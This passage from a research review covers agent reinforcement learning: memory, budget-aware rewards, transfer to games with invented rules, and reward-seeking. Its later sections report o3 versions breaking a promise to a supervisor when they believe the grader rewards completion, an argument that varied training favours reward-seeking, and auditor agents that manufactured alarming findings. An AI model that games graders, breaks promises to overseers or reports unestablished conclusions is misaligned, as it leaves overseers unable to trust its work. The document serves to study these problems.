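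Li and colleagues also report costs for WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, with five attempts at each. APEX cost $318, or about 7.8 cents per attempt, and the agent without memory cost $278, or about 6.8 cents. On the Reddit-style site, APEX succeeded 68.2% of the time in the last three attempts, compared with 45.7% without memory. On map tasks, the rates were closer, at 57.6% and 56.3%. Like LaMer, APEX needs an environment that lets it restart the same task.

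### When should an agent stop looking?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found that penalizing an agent for each action, the simplest way to discourage unnecessary ones, does not teach it when to stop. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could not see. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run code based on a guess. Each action multiplied the final reward by a factor below 1, and the researchers varied the penalty for tests relative to the penalty for running code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always ran a test before its first piece of code, even when the penalty for testing was relatively large.

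A small separate model then estimated the file's format from its name, and the researchers put these probabilities into the prompt. After training with the probabilities, the agent varied its behaviour with the costs, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The gain is modest, but ordinary training on the same files and names had not made the agent's behaviour this flexible.

Ding and colleagues explain the choice with a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by γ. Their rule is to guess as soon as one box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. This is optimal with two boxes, because one check reveals where the prize is, but with three it can lead to too much checking. For example, if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and γ is 0.4, the rule is to check first. That gives an average reward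 of 0.4 × (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27, while guessing immediately gives 0.34.

Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 94% of games when the prompt stated the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. The 23% is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because applying the rule requires knowing the probabilities.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence on resource limits, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4B and 9B parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing code that calls simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid game. The budget limited turns, tokens or calls to the apps, depending on the experiment. The prompt showed the total budget and the amount left at every turn.

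Even when told the budget was 36 turns, the untrained 9B model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within it, and the 4B model only 19%. The researchers then compared eleven rewards, including one for success alone. For some of these rewards, the table shows the gap from the best reward at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| What happens when an attempt exceeds its budget | Average gap to the best |
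|---|---|
| A penalty that depends on how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.92 |
| The attempt continues but earns 0 | 3.33 |
| A penalty that rises along a curve | 3.82 |
| The attempt continues but earns −1 | 6.00 |
| The program ends the attempt | 7.56 |
| A penalty that rises in a straight line | 14.01 |

Lamb and colleagues found that letting an attempt finish after it exceeded its budget, then giving it zero reward, worked better than ending it at the limit. If another attempt in the group succeeds within budget, the one that went over gets a negative advantage, and training discourages its actions both before and after the limit. T3 did gain from cutting attempts short, but it cut them when they stalled, not at a fixed budget. Letting attempts run on uses more resources during training to produce an agent that uses fewer afterward.

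Agents trained with a reward of −1 generally kept to their budgets most reliably but solved somewhat fewer tasks. Under this reward, an agent scores higher by failing within the budget than by succeeding just outside it, so it may give up near the limit. The researchers compared the rewards using only one random seed in each setting, so the order of the top three could easily change.

The trained agents saved turns partly by combining calls. With a budget of ten turns, three of them made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever its budget. When information is hidden, combining calls has the same drawback as submitting several moves at once. These budgets also treat all calls alike, so deleting a file uses as much of the budget as reading one, and an agent can stay well within its budget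 and still do irreversible damage.

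## Do the learned strategies carry over to new environments?

Most of the gains described so far come from tests in the environment where the agent trained, or in a harder version of it. T3 and LaMer, for example, kept part of their lead on harder puzzles with the same rules. A higher score in these tests could mean that the agent knows one environment well, that it has a general way of gathering information, or that it has become good at producing what the scorer rewards.

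### Changing the rules without announcing it

The two-digit code game shows how to separate knowledge of a game from the ability to investigate. Suppose the program swaps its two counts, giving misplaced digits first, without telling the agent. The code is 23. The agent guesses 12 and receives "1, 0", which it reads as one digit in the right place. Following the strategy it learned, it guesses 13, receives "0, 1" and concludes that the code must be 32. It guesses 32 and receives "2, 0", which used to mean a win, but the game continues.

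Reversing a two-digit code swaps its counts, so an agent using the old strategy always deduces the reversed code. It now wins only when the code is 12 or 34, because it happens to guess those along the way. An agent that knows only the old game will keep losing, but if it checks its assumptions against the replies, it can work out what changed and will play well from the next game on.

This test would not detect an agent that acts mainly to satisfy the scorer, because such an agent has reason to look for the code as long as it believes the scorer checks the code. To detect one, a tester would have to keep the game the same and change what the agent believes about the scoring.

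| Change | An agent that knows one environment | An agent that investigates well | An agent that pleases the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules, not announced | Does badly and stays there | Does badly, then recovers | May also recover, if recovery scores well |
| Every reply becomes "Unknown" | Loses little if it mostly guesses | Loses most of its advantage | Depends on what it expects to score well |
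| Same task, new belief about what earns reward | Acts as before | Acts as before | Follows the new belief |

A real agent may be a mixture, so it may respond to more than one of these changes.

### Games with invented rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents learn unfamiliar rules, using 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or defy common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. The agent receives a goal and a list of actions, and must discover the rules by playing the same game several times. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, also uses unfamiliar interactive environments, but Li and colleagues point out that they are visual, so scores also depend on how well a model interprets images.

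Agents played 15 of the games five times each and five harder games ten times each. The evaluation measures learning by comparing the end of each series with the beginning:

learning gain = average score in the last k episodes − average score in the first k episodes,

where k is 2 for the ordinary games and 3 for the harder ones. The harder games count for half of the total.

Li and colleagues tested eleven models without changing their weights. The models played through OpenCode, a harness (a program around a model) that lets a model look back at earlier feedback, run calculations and keep files. The researchers also tried six simpler ways of using experience with three of the models. One kept nothing between episodes, another kept the full record, and the other four turned experience into lessons, procedures or a new prompt.

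The table gives some of the results on a common scale.

| Player | Harness or method | Highest score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
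| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full record | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing kept | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Full record | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Nothing kept | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Best human in each game | | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

Current models can learn unfamiliar rules from experience. The gains disappear when the agent keeps nothing between episodes, so they don't come from repetition alone. Opus 5 lost 5.1 points in that condition. An agent without memory has no reason to get worse, so this loss gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

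The harness made a large difference. Opus 5 learned more with Claude Code than with OpenCode, and GPT-5.6-SOL's highest score was 74.3 with Codex, compared with 57.0 with OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to companies training their models to use their own harnesses.

Of the six simpler methods, keeping the full record worked best for Kimi K3. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries can turn weak evidence into firm rules. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, an agent wrote an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. But with Opus 5, keeping the full record produced only the third-best learning gain of the six, so the evidence for doing so is not strong.

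The comparison with humans is also less clear than it looks, because the human score of 84.3 comes from the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, selected by that same score, while the agents' scores are averages over several runs. The five best students in each game averaged 75.1, below Opus 5.5. Humans varied their approach more than the agents. After a worse episode, the three best students in each game set a personal record in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

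In the logs, some models chose actions poorly in familiar ways. In a game about a king's tastes, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the king's earlier reactions, while Kimi K3 used those reactions to decide which property of the food to test next. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated the rules for assigning rooms but left no safe room for a later guest.

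### Same rule, different surroundings

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved with and without these changes. The table gives the average rise in score per episode over ten episodes.

| Model and harness | Nothing changes | Surroundings change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
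| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game repeated exactly, and less than half as fast when the surroundings changed. An agent that remembers "the third item worked" will appear to learn quickly until the menu changes. In one run of the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

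All the agents still improved when the surroundings changed within a game, so at least part of their knowledge carried over. The benchmark does not test whether playing one game makes an agent better at discovering the rules of another.

### Repairing a failure without learning a general lesson

Agents learn much less when they have only failures to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, gave each agent a series of tasks that its model had failed in all three attempts. After each failure, the agent updated its stored lessons, its written skills or the guidance in its harness, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent never received a verdict, a score or a correct solution, and it could not learn from its occasional successes.

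Across ten models and four environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, agents solved some of the tasks they had just failed when they retried them, but their results on tasks they had never seen barely improved and sometimes got worse. Extending the ALFWorld series to 800 tasks did not change this.

Part of the recovery may be luck. A model that solves a task 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and could then succeed on the next try without having learned anything. But luck cannot explain the lack of progress on new tasks.

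One reason is that models misdiagnose their failures. Of the memory updates checked for Qwen3.5-27B in ALFWorld, 46.5% identified the wrong cause and 41.3% treated something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. Other updates dropped an important condition, for example turning "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page. GPT-5.6-Sol made fewer such mistakes, but still identified the wrong cause in 31.0% of its ALFWorld updates.

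Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson that they could not verify by hand, then retested the agents in five combinations of model, method and environment. In four of the five, the agents still did no better on new tasks than they did with no lessons. The remaining lessons were correct but too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Learning from successful attempts helped much more than revealing the verdicts or letting the agent investigate its failures further. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a success shows how a whole procedure fits together. But the successful attempts also came from different tasks, which the model had already solved three times out of three. They may have helped more because lessons from ordinary tasks apply to more of the new ones.

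### Testing a guess before relying on it

An agent can also check a suspected rule by running an experiment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in World of Workflows, a simulated company database where actions have side effects that the software does not report. For example, assigning a laptop to an employee might raise the laptop's priority, and a later transfer would then break company policy.

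WorldAbduct looks through past attempts for changes that no reply explained and proposes hidden rules that would account for them. A second agent then tests each proposal in a fresh copy of the environment, and only rules that pass enter the harness's permanent record. In one case, the evidence suggested that the system increased the cost of items that cost more than $10,000, but tests with cheaper items showed that it altered costs whenever someone created an item.

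Gao and colleagues compared it with two methods that learn from experience without such tests. MemoHarness revises the harness based on past cases, and WorldEvolver records the changes visible in the software's replies. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking policy.

| Model | No learning or special harness | WorldEvolver | MemoHarness | WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
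| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35 | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, giving the other two methods an extra round of learning did not change their results. Removing the tests from WorldAbduct reduced its score from 75% to 65%, the same as MemoHarness. The agent still finished as many tasks, but it broke policy more often because it acted on rules that were too narrow or too broad. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test set of 20 tasks, so each of these 10-point differences may represent two tasks.

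The quality of the rules is more convincing. Of the 54 facts that the agents recorded, 49 were fully correct, five were missing a condition and none was wrong. The tests took 13 to 19 interactions each on average. That is manageable in a copy of a database, but running the tests in the real one would be much riskier.

The agent's stored knowledge is specific to one environment. A different company would have different hidden rules, and Gao and colleagues built up separate knowledge for two simulators of scientific work. The guess-and-test procedure worked in all three environments, but people had designed it.

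### What follows for reinforcement learning

These three studies changed what the agent remembered or how its harness worked, so they measure how well an already trained model learns in a new environment. None compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether training on outcome rewards improves this ability. An experiment could test this by measuring a model's performance on the invented games before and after reinforcement learning on other interactive tasks.

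An agent that writes itself lessons from failures can store a mistaken explanation. Training on outcome rewards avoids this problem because the algorithm does not need an explanation. But GRPO also needs at least some successes, which is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found using a different method. And when every training task shares the same layout, an agent that memorised a menu position earns the same reward as one that learned the rule.

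### When a model learns what the scorer wants

A strategy can carry over to new environments and still be a bad one. The customer-service agent that left repairs to the customer had found a shortcut within one environment, but working out what will get a high score is useful in any environment that has a score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output.

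If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers which describe a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
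4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The researchers could have put these claims in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe them or might recognise a test. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when their preferences are reversed.

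They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
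|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow in 14 coding tests that involved harmless style preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The gaps stayed small when the documents described conflicts between users and developers or between users and the law, with no grader involved. These small gaps make a general increase in obedience unlikely. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later versions just learn the documents better, because better learning would enlarge an existing preference for the grader but barely change a gap near zero.

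The measure did respond to known differences. On one matter of style, the grader gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The trend may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but the original trend comes from a single training run, so this negative result makes it harder to treat the trend as a general law.

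### How a trait can spread without a reward of its own

Nobody has to reward reward-seeking directly for it to become more common. An outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including traits that merely tend to accompany success. The Price equation, from population genetics, describes this effect. If training simply imitated the successful attempts, the share of attempts with trait z would change by

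Δz̄ = Cov(R, z) ÷ R̄,

where R is the reward, R̄ is its average and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the model reasons about the grader in 40% of the successful ones and 20% of the failures, or 30% overall. The covariance is 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives an increase of 10 points, to 40%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training a small artificial policy with GRPO can change traits that the reward does not measure. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but a trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively with it became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

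A behaviour's initial frequency also affects how it changes during reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts this change from the initial frequency and the behaviour's reward advantage g, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. In the simplest equation of this type, each batch raises the behaviour's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to g. Using measurements taken before reinforcement learning, the report's equation predicted whether different rewards would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

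### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on reinforcement learning pipelines for language models. One such pressure may be the diversity of the training. *Physics of RL*, which uses a separate toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

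A simple calculation, not taken from either work, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by using a skill specific to that environment or by working out what the grader checks. Both earn the same reward, but the model initially uses the specific skill ten times as often. The whole run has enough compute to raise the log-odds of a successful behaviour relative to unsuccessful ones by 4 if every batch reinforces it.

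With one environment, every batch reinforces both the skill specific to that environment and the general skill of working out what the grader checks, so the specific skill stays ten times as common. With ten environments, each specific skill is reinforced in only a tenth of the batches and gains 0.4. The general skill is reinforced in every batch, so it gains the full 4. The difference of 3.6 multiplies the general skill's frequency relative to each specific skill by e^3.6, or about 37, which takes it from a tenth as common to 3.7 times as common.

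More generally, if the specific skill starts r times as common, a run with total gain T and m environments favours the general strategy when

T × (1 − 1/m) > ln r.

In this example, three environments would be enough. But if the specific skill started out more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as common, no number of environments would reverse the order without more compute.

The calculation makes strong assumptions:

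- The model already uses the general strategy occasionally.
- That strategy earns as much as the specific skill in every environment.
- Practice in one environment strengthens it equally in all the others, while specific skills don't transfer at all.
- Reinforcement does not weaken as success becomes common.

None of these is exactly true of a language model. Skills learned on one website help on another, which reduces the advantage of the general strategy. A model that tries to predict the grader will also sometimes guess wrong and lose reward.

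Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at first. These are reasons to expect varied training to favour general strategies, but the evidence from o3 concerns more training and does not isolate the effect of variety.

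### Useful habits can spread the same way

The calculation also applies to general strategies that are harmless. Ruling out possibilities that a reply contradicts works in many environments, and so does changing one thing at a time. Varied training should favour these habits over memorised menu positions for the same reason that it could favour reward-seeking.

Whether honest investigation or reward-seeking spreads more then depends largely on the scoring. If the grader is accurate, both can earn the same reward and the more common habit stays more common, but if the grader has a loophole, reward-seeking earns more. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding environments where the two conflict may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well there too.

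In at least one experiment, training a model to behave well also improved its behaviour in situations outside the training data. A team at OpenAI added a small share of examples that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about uncertainty to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests of behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*.

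Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviours that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. The task has a hidden state that the agent can uncover only by choosing good questions. The trained model matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on an overall measure of auditing. Its skill also carried over to a different harness and to harder targets, whose hidden behaviour came from training instead of instructions.

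That version learned from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target. Half of its training batch used targets with nothing planted in them, to discourage false alarms. Rosu and Wang had first tried simpler rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one for whether the agent identified the planted behaviour. Under those rewards, the agent learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.
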